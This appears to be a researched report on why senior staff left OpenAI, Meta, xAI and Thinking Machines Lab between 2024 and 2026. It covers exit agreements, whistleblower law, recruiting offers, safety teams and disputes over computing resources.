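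OpenAI was also growing quickly. Goldman reported in May 2024 that hundreds of people had joined after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many with backgrounds in products, sales and marketing. Researchers who had joined a small noncommercial lab could become a minority without losing a dispute. ChatGPT's success probably contributed to both the board crisis and the later exits, which would make the crisis look like a bigger cause of the exits than it was. But hiring alone can't explain why a group of about 30 lost nearly half its members.

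Rival employers made leaving OpenAI easier. Leike and Schulman could continue their research at Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati could raise money for companies of their own. The pay that rivals offered people who left in 2024 is mostly unknown. Anthropic's existence does not explain when Leike left, because the company had existed since 2021 and he stayed at OpenAI for three more years.

Exhaustion probably contributed too, at least for McGrew, who said he was taking a break. Brockman took an extended leave in August 2024 although he had been on the winning side of the dispute, so fatigue also affected people who still had confidence in Altman.

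The crisis therefore probably led some safety researchers to leave sooner, but it explains the departures from September onward much less well. Murati, McGrew and Zoph all kept senior jobs for ten months after Altman's return, and none publicly blamed the crisis for their decision to leave. Most employees may have felt little of the safety researchers' distress. In June 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after.

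## Exit agreements and the right to speak, 2024 to 2026

Few people who left OpenAI before the summer of 2024 criticised it in public. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported one reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024): OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity.

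### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI gave employees equity in the form of units, and they tended to assume that the company could not take back units that had vested. Former employees then leaked hundreds of pages of exit papers to Vox, revealing how much power OpenAI had kept over those units.

OpenAI sent departing employees a letter requiring anyone with vested units to sign a general release within 60 days to keep those units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past grievances, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Employees who signed got nothing new in return, because the contract treated their vested units as the payment for signing.

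Departing employees also had to keep the agreement secret, and even admitting it existed was a violation. Colleagues who were thinking of resigning therefore had little chance of learning what they would face. People outside the company could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of the agreement or because they had nothing to criticise.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days instead of 60, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him he would be excluded from future share sales.

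Under its founding documents, the company that held the units had complete discretion over who could take part in these sales and could reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

### What refusing could cost

Suppose a researcher leaves with vested units worth $2 million and has $250,000 in savings. If she refuses to sign the exit agreement and the company cancels her units, she loses 89% of her wealth. If it only excludes her from sales, she still has $2 million on paper but can't use it to buy a house.

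She doesn't know what the company will do. Say she puts the chance of cancellation at 10% and the chance of exclusion at 30%, and thinks that exclusion would halve what the units are worth to her. Her expected loss is then:

0.10 × $2,000,000 + 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

If she refused to sign, she would be paying half a million dollars for a right to criticise her former employer that she may never want to use. The threat can therefore persuade her to sign even if the company has never carried it out. After signing, she could still lose any unsold units if she broke her promise not to criticise the company.

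Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign. He put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. He had earlier estimated, in an online discussion started by simeon_c, that he was giving up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Together, these estimates imply that the family would have had about $300,000 left. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

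Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but not necessarily reveal the facts behind it.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

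Vox then published documents with the executives' signatures. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, which contained the 60-day rule and the company's powers over share sales. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule plainly. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

Chief executives sign long legal papers on their lawyers' advice, so Altman may have approved these powers without reading the documents. He may also not have known that staff were using the powers to threaten people, although he had every opportunity to find out. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept because the letter he signed was so explicit. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's statement.

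Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If that was true, Kokotajlo had not lost his equity. The company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement or non-solicitation clauses, CNBC reported. Non-solicitation clauses typically stop people from recruiting former colleagues, so this promise may also have made it easier for a departing team leader to hire her old team.

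OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing "a majority" of former employees. Senior people are probably more likely to negotiate a mutual promise, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which doesn't address whether they had to sign an agreement.

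OpenAI changed the policy within a week of the first article. Employees' anger probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the bad publicity. The clause can't be the only reason for polite farewells, because Murati, McGrew and Zoph were just as polite in September 2024, four months after OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

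On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay that someone had already earned.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
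3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier lab to sign by name. The anonymous signatures are some evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI, though four people can't represent the whole staff. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

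The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who advised the group for free, called employees "an important line of safety defence".

The fourth principle was the most demanding for the companies. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go public until one did. They did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's anonymous hotline, but the signatories had also asked for a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

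In July the law firm representing one or more anonymous whistleblowers publicised a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. The company also allegedly required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep agreements confidential even when those agreements broke securities law, and to give up the payments that Congress offers whistleblowers.

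The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. These were allegations by lawyers for one side. They went beyond the problem OpenAI had addressed in May, because a company can allow public criticism and still illegally discourage people from contacting a regulator. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the same concern with Altman in August, writing that the agreements might be "stifling" protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

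### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may be short enough for a researcher to memorize and take to a rival. Foreign governments may want it too, as Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board. Safety information can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help someone trying to build one. The Right to Warn signatories accepted much of this and included an exception for trade secrets in their third principle.

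These reasons support confidentiality agreements much better than non-disparagement clauses. A researcher can call her former employer reckless without revealing a training method. Keeping the exit contract secret didn't protect any technology either. One participant in the discussion that simeon_c started had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements at least three times and thought them reasonable, but considered non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic".

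The distinction can be hard to apply. Another participant had met many people who were unsure what their agreements covered and so said almost nothing about the company. Even a forecast, like the planning date in Aschenbrenner's document, can be sensitive, because a researcher's belief that AGI will arrive soon may rest on unpublished results. A confidentiality agreement without clear limits can therefore discourage criticism nearly as much as a clause that forbids it.

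### What California law protects

Under California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against one who does, according to the text published by FindLaw. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the state's frontier AI law.

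Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

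Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law, and it is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The protections also apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that legislators removed contractors from the bill. Their removal probably excludes the staff of third-party evaluators such as METR, which tests models for several labs.

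Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who reported on the investigation every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, but an accused officer or director doesn't receive the quarterly updates, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Employers must tell staff about their rights in writing every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who sues and wins can recover lawyers' fees.

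The following hypothetical cases apply SB 53 alone. Other whistleblower laws might cover some of them, particularly if the company had done something illegal.

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model about to be released gives expert help with a nerve agent | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
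| A sales engineer reports the same danger | Probably only if he is reporting a violation of the law |
| A contractor reports it | No |
| The safety tester gives her results to a newspaper | No, because the press is not among the protected recipients |
| A researcher reports that managers refused a safety team the computing power they had promised | Not unless this also violates the law or creates a danger of the required kind |
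| An employee reports that a chatbot is harming many users, one at a time | Probably not as a catastrophic risk, because the harm does not come from a single incident |

SB 53 partly fulfills the second Right to Warn principle but does little for the third and fourth. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a critic said legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain threats. The law is also of limited use to staff who take a dispute public, a problem that became more pressing when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

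### The federal bill and unsold equity

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups supported the bill in a letter to the Senate committee responsible for it. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to that committee on the day it was introduced.

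Better whistleblower laws would still leave former employees with a financial reason to avoid harming the company. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, in July 2026, when he had just started his own company and still had vested OpenAI equity he couldn't sell. He described it as a "huge proportion" of his net worth and said he was stressed about what would happen to it. He didn't say this affected how he talked about OpenAI, but someone in his position has good reason to hope the company's value doesn't fall before he can sell.

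## Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 and 2026

A rival can recruit a researcher who holds unsold equity by offering her more than it is worth, and Meta tried this in 2025. Sam Altman claimed that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had failed to hire OpenAI's people with offers of $100 million. At the end of June, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman was at least partly wrong, because Meta had just hired four OpenAI employees.

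Two younger labs then lost most of their founders. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by the end of March 2026, as had four of the six co-founders of Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, by July. Money may not explain every exit, although rich companies were offering researchers very high pay throughout this period. Some people left without any known offer from a rival, and others had been arguing with their chief executive for months.

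### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI team. Meta spent billions more hiring researchers and engineers, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025).

According to Fortune (2025), the four from OpenAI were Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led its Perception team. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang would lead with Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub. In his memo, he named eleven other recruits. Siegler counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google, and one each from Anthropic and a start-up called Sesame in *Zuck's Eleven*.

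OpenAI responded by promising staff it would fight to keep them and telling them it was "recalibrating" pay, according to a headline in Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Its leaders evidently thought money was a large part of the problem. They also had a reason to prefer that explanation, since losing people to a very rich company is less embarrassing than losing them because they dislike their managers.

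The recruits may have wanted other things from a new lab too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to choose their technical approach.

Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI, and the way Meta paid them may have contributed. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, write that Meta and Google offered large packages of stock options that vested unusually fast, so researchers could sometimes cash them in within months and then had less reason to stay.

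### Wang's authority and LeCun's exit

The new division described in Zuckerberg's memo took in existing Meta staff, including the teams behind its Llama language models, the product teams, and FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), according to Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun, who had co-founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist, now formally reported to Wang.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab, the group Wang ran himself. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reports that by 11 November LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave and start a company.

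LeCun gave his reasons in a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and said Wang had no experience of how people do research or of what would put a researcher off. But Particle News reports that LeCun also said Wang was not directing his work. He seems to have objected more to the arrangement than to any particular order.

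He also disagreed with Meta about what to study. He considers large language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and described Meta's recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". His new company is working on systems that learn from video and spatial data to predict how the physical world behaves. He said the split between research and products predated Llama 4, because the product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over FAIR's new ones. He also said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult".

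LeCun predicted that many more people would leave the AI division, but gave no numbers. The newcomers' pay may have made departures more likely. A researcher with ten years at FAIR could see that Meta would pay outsiders many times her salary and put them in charge of its most important models. She might reasonably conclude that joining another lab was the quickest way to get more money or influence. LeCun said only that it remained to be seen whether the offers had been a good idea, and didn't say that his colleagues resented the pay.

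### The dispute over Llama 4's results

LeCun traced Zuckerberg's loss of trust to Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. He said the team had used different versions of the model for different standard tests, so the results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was very upset, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this", and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

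Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier said that outsiders got different results from Meta's because of differences between cloud services, according to Particle News. This doesn't answer the charge, because Meta's results could mislead people even if every cloud service ran the models perfectly. A company with one version of a model that is better at conversation and another that is better at mathematics could test each on its best subject and present the results as those of a single model.

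LeCun's account also has weaknesses. He said he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, so he probably learned much of this from colleagues. He was also starting a company on the premise that such models are a mistake. But his claim about the different versions had support long before he left, because their use became known almost immediately after the release. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction is harder to check.

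If he is right about Zuckerberg, Meta made its large offers partly because Zuckerberg had lost trust in the lab's existing staff and wanted outsiders to replace them. OpenAI's losses to those offers would then be partly the result of a problem inside Meta's lab.

### How xAI lost its founders

Published counts of xAI's founders differ because some include Musk and others count only the eleven besides him. The dates below come from Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) and AI Directory.

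| Date | Who left | Founders remaining | Next step or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | 10 | Joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | 9 | — |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | 8 | Started an investment firm |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | 7 | Health |
| 9–10 February 2026 | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba | 5 | Reported tension over model performance, in Ba's case |
| 26 February 2026 | Toby Pohlen | 4 | — |
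| Mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | 2 | — |
| Late March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | 0 | — |

Three founders left in roughly the first two and a half years, and eight in the next three months. The timing of Yang's illness was presumably a coincidence, but the other seven probably did not decide independently to leave in the same few weeks. They may have been reacting to the same events or to each other.

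Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying in shares and valuing it at $250 billion. On 11 February Musk told staff that he was reorganising xAI around four product areas, and that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Wu and Ba had already announced their departures, so the reorganisation may have been a response to them, or the two may have known about it beforehand.

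Musk presented the departures as part of his plan. He said the reorganisation had required "parting ways with some people" and that some employees suit the early stage of a company better than later ones. In March he added that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job. xAI then reportedly paused the project, a result Musk is unlikely to have planned. Musk also apologised to good applicants whom the company had turned down, and began going through their old applications.

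Former employees complained about the research itself. Two of them told Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that xAI was always trying to catch up with its rivals. One said "there's almost zero risky bet". The other recalled that leaders disagreed about which features to build and infighting sometimes held up the work. Many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. One of the two said "you survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If that was typical, voice, in Hirschman's sense, was of little use to staff, and people who disagreed with Musk had good reason to leave. But both sources were anonymous former employees, and the founders mostly said little. Ba thanked Musk and promised to remain a friend of the team.

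The SpaceX merger probably made it easier for xAI's founders to afford to leave. Field writes that it gave employees with equity more money to pay for their own projects, and several former staff announced new companies. The Next Web argues that xAI's problems can't have been mainly financial, because the founders left just as the company gained SpaceX's resources and a $250 billion valuation. This underestimates what the merger did for the founders' own finances, which would help explain when they left, though not why they wanted to.

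### What happened to xAI's safety staff

xAI seems to have had very few safety specialists. The Washington Post found that only two or three people worked on preventing serious harm, according to ForkLog. In the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff who helped shape the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent material. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that this alarmed some of them.

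Three people responsible for safety left xAI in the weeks before January 2026, when users were creating thousands of sexualised images an hour with Grok. They were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who worked on making models safe after their initial training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* says that none of them gave a reason. One of Field's sources said, without naming anyone, that xAI had let its safety team go, which would make these departures dismissals.

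The same source called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said models got little review beyond basic filters for things like images of child sexual abuse. Musk's published chart of the new structure had no safety team. He responded that safety is everyone's job and that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a separate team for it. That might work if every engineer had the time and authority to delay a release, but Field's second source said that engineers put changes straight into the product and that for a long time nobody reviewed them.

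A lawsuit filed in June 2026 instead blames Ba. Devin Kim, who led research tooling for Grok and reported to Ba, says xAI dismissed him in September 2025 because he kept raising safety concerns. He had been about to present his findings to the company's leaders. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, Musk had told xAI to follow the law and test its models properly. The suit alleges that Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than a poor one, and that in August 2025 he misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by European law until Musk intervened.

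No court had tested these claims when eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) appeared. They are hard to reconcile with the account of Field's second source, who said that Musk regarded safety as censorship and wanted the model "more unhinged", though Musk may have cared about legal testing and still wanted a cruder chatbot. Whether Kim is right also affects how to count the departures. Nolan describes Ba as the head of xAI's research and safety efforts, so his resignation would count as the loss of a safety leader, but if Kim is right, Ba was the main opponent of that work.

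### Zoph's break with Murati

Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Andrew Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, joining Meta late that year. A bigger split in January 2026 involved Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, who had left OpenAI on the same day as Murati in 2024.

On 12 January Zoph, his co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a leading researcher, met Murati. All three had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction, according to a press report reproduced in Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. The company was behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. The three had urged Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, but the talks had not led to a deal. Two days after the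 meeting Murati fired Zoph, and OpenAI immediately hired all three.

The companies gave conflicting explanations. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Woo and Palazzolo report in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that she also cited poor performance and conversations with competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that OpenAI had been arranging the hiring for weeks. She said that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

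Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" and had never cited performance or unethical conduct as the reason, according to Newswav's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*. A source in WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* said that when Murati dismissed him, she did not know he was going to OpenAI. Both statements could be accurate, because she could have known since Monday that he might leave but not where he would go, particularly as he had also talked to Meta.

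The conflict seems to have come before the offers. WIRED's *Thinking Machines Cofounder’s Office Relationship Preceded His Termination* reports that Murati had spoken to Zoph about his relationship with a colleague in another department. Zoph and Murati's working relationship broke down over the following months, and he began speaking to competitors. A report reproduced by Infinity Compliance says he had been talking with Altman since October about returning. The personal conflict can't explain why Metz and Schoenholz left with him, though, and another WIRED source said the changes had followed a long disagreement about "the product, the technology, and the future".

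### Were the offers the real reason?

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that some people were getting "insane packages to return to OpenAI". The researcher also said that unclear product plans had frustrated staff, but that the company had recently dealt with this. The account is second-hand and includes no figures, and it may fit those who left later better than it fits Zoph. Still, the researcher had no obvious reason to favour either side.

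Money and strategy are hard to separate at a start-up because most of the pay is in shares. Suppose a researcher owns 0.5% of a company valued at $12 billion, a stake worth $60 million on paper. If she thinks the company has a one in four chance of keeping its value and will otherwise be worth nothing, she should value her stake at $15 million. A rival's offer of $25 million in cash and safer shares would then be a raise. If investors had valued the company at $50 billion and she thought its chances were the same, her stake would be worth $62.5 million to her and she would probably refuse the offer.

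So an employee who loses confidence in the chief executive's plan also thinks her pay has fallen. When she leaves for a better offer, she can honestly say she left for the money, although she might have refused the same offer a year earlier. This may be why the anonymous sources disagree about whether the Thinking Machines exits were about money or the company's direction.

Five people left that week, and four of them joined OpenAI, according to The Information. The move looks like recruitment, since OpenAI had negotiated with three of them together. Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, who would report to Simo, the head of products, rather than to OpenAI's head of research. Kahn and Goldman think Zoph and the others may have wanted to do more applied work, or Simo may have wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising, and both could be true.

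### Lilian Weng's exit

The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that 13 of Thinking Machines Lab's 42 founding members had left by May 2026. In July, Lilian Weng, who had joined the lab after leaving OpenAI in 2024, became the fourth co-founder to leave. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and that stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had felt guilty about trying to rest while the company hurried to finish its first open-weight model.

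OpenAI hired her within days to work on using AI to improve AI. The Next Web doubts that this is the calmer job she wanted. But she had asked for more predictable work with clearer limits, and a researcher with one subject and no company to run might well have that, even if the subject is important. The seven months she described also began around the time Zoph and the others left, which may have given the remaining founders more to do. Her explanation is believable, and OpenAI's pay may also have influenced where she went next.

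### Which exits pay explains

| Exits | Dispute | Pay offer | Research direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers to Meta | None reported | Up to $100 million, according to Altman | Similar work in a new lab | Seven named by 30 June 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Over Wang's authority | None reported | Rejected Meta's focus on language models | Within months of the reorganisation |
| xAI's founders | Reported tension, no open fight | Unknown in most cases | Former staff complained of copying rivals | Eight of eleven in three months |
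| Tulloch | None reported | Probably very large | Unclear | Alone, late 2025 |
| Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz | With Murati | Large, according to an anonymous source | Disagreed about products and a sale | Same day |
| Weng | None reported | Unknown | Moved to a new subject | Rejoined OpenAI within days |

Pay best explains Tulloch's move and the moves from OpenAI to Meta. In these cases a much richer employer was hiring aggressively, and nobody has reported a quarrel that would account for the exits. Pay probably also explains why some Thinking Machines staff followed Zoph. The offer seems to have determined where Zoph went, and perhaps when, but his relationship with Murati had already broken down.

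LeCun's departure is the clearest case that pay does not explain. He left Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, for a start-up because he rejected its research direction and the authority it had given Wang. Pay also fails to explain the rush of exits from xAI in early 2026. Rivals had been offering researchers huge sums since mid-2025, yet only one xAI founder left between that summer and the end of the year. The merger, Musk's demands and the example of the first few people to leave are more likely explanations than another rise in pay.

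## Compute disputes and reorganised safety teams at OpenAI, late 2025 to autumn 2026

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI less than two months after Yann LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave Meta, and for partly similar reasons. Both men doubted that refining today's large language models was the best way to make AI more capable. LeCun objected to the authority Meta had given Alexandr Wang, while Tworek's main problem was that he couldn't get enough computing power for his research.

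### How OpenAI ranks its projects

In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen described how OpenAI decides which projects to fund. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. How they then divide computing power shows the roughly 500 research staff which projects matter most. Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects OpenAI couldn't fund for the time being, and that people were very creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for chips.

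OpenAI researchers apply for computing credits. One person told the Financial Times that life outside the central teams was becoming "increasingly political", in a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

The advantage of a central ranking is that the people doing it can compare everything the lab is working on, but frequent reviews are hard on slow projects. If a project has a 90% chance of keeping its computing power at each review, it has a 53% chance of keeping it through a year with six reviews and a 28% chance with twelve. A team improving an existing model can show a higher test score at every review, while a team trying to build a new kind of model may have no results to show for a year.

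### The "code red" and what OpenAI cut

Chen also said on the podcast that a lab should avoid getting caught up in competing with rivals' latest models. The interview came out on 1 December 2025, the same day Altman sent staff his "code red" memo and two weeks after Google released Gemini 3.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personal, according to Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal. To make room, he delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge", and Gizmodo reports that he planned to move some people between teams temporarily. Fortune (2025) reported that eight days later Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, told a conference that much of the effort was about improving the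 models faster in a few areas.

All the projects Altman reportedly delayed were products, so advertising and shopping may have lost more resources because of the memo than long-term research did. Some of the research cuts also began before the memo, as OpenAI had been closing projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to narrow its focus. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but the company made no profit and had committed to spend more than $1 trillion on computing power. A former employee told the Financial Times that a company trying to have the best model every quarter often has to do what it knows best. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thought model quality mattered less than the hundreds of millions of people in the habit of using ChatGPT. If she is right, OpenAI could fall behind for a while without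 serious harm, and so had less reason to treat Gemini 3 as an emergency.

Besides closing Sora in March 2026, OpenAI halted an instant checkout feature and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI was concentrating on its main language models and on selling them to businesses, and it cut both research and products that didn't help with this.

### Tworek's disagreement with Pachocki

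Tworek had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Chen used that programme as his example of OpenAI's willingness to make unpopular bets. Chen said that more than two years earlier, existing training methods were working so well that few people saw a need for anything else.

Tworek next wanted to study continual learning, which is difficult because a model such as the one behind ChatGPT does nearly all its learning before release. It can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change the model, and training it further on new material can damage what it learned earlier. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, Tworek argues that a model has no good way to update its beliefs after failing at a problem, and he says he wouldn't call a model AGI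 unless it could get itself unstuck.

People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that he had asked for more staff as well as more computing power. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki preferred the existing language-model design and also disagreed with Tworek's specific approach. Tworek might have got the computing power with a different proposal on the same subject if Pachocki mainly doubted the approach, but no proposal would have persuaded Pachocki if he thought the existing design would be enough.

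Either way, the dispute ended without a test of who was right, because Pachocki had the authority to refuse the experiment the chips it needed.

Tworek announced his departure on 5 January 2026. In his farewell note, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAl'* (2026), he wrote warmly about his seven years at the company but said he wanted to explore types of research that were difficult to do there. He was more critical in a later interview, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said organisation charts determined what people could study, because teams had fixed responsibilities and research that crossed them was hard to arrange. He also thought very high pay made researchers cautious, since they didn't want to risk their jobs on an idea that might fail. OpenAI had reportedly just removed a holding period on new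 employees' shares, which might make them slightly more willing to take such risks.

But Tworek said all the major labs were refining the same basic design and had little room for anyone who wanted to do something else. Another chief scientist facing the same competitors would probably have refused him too, so he might have left even if he had got on well with Pachocki.

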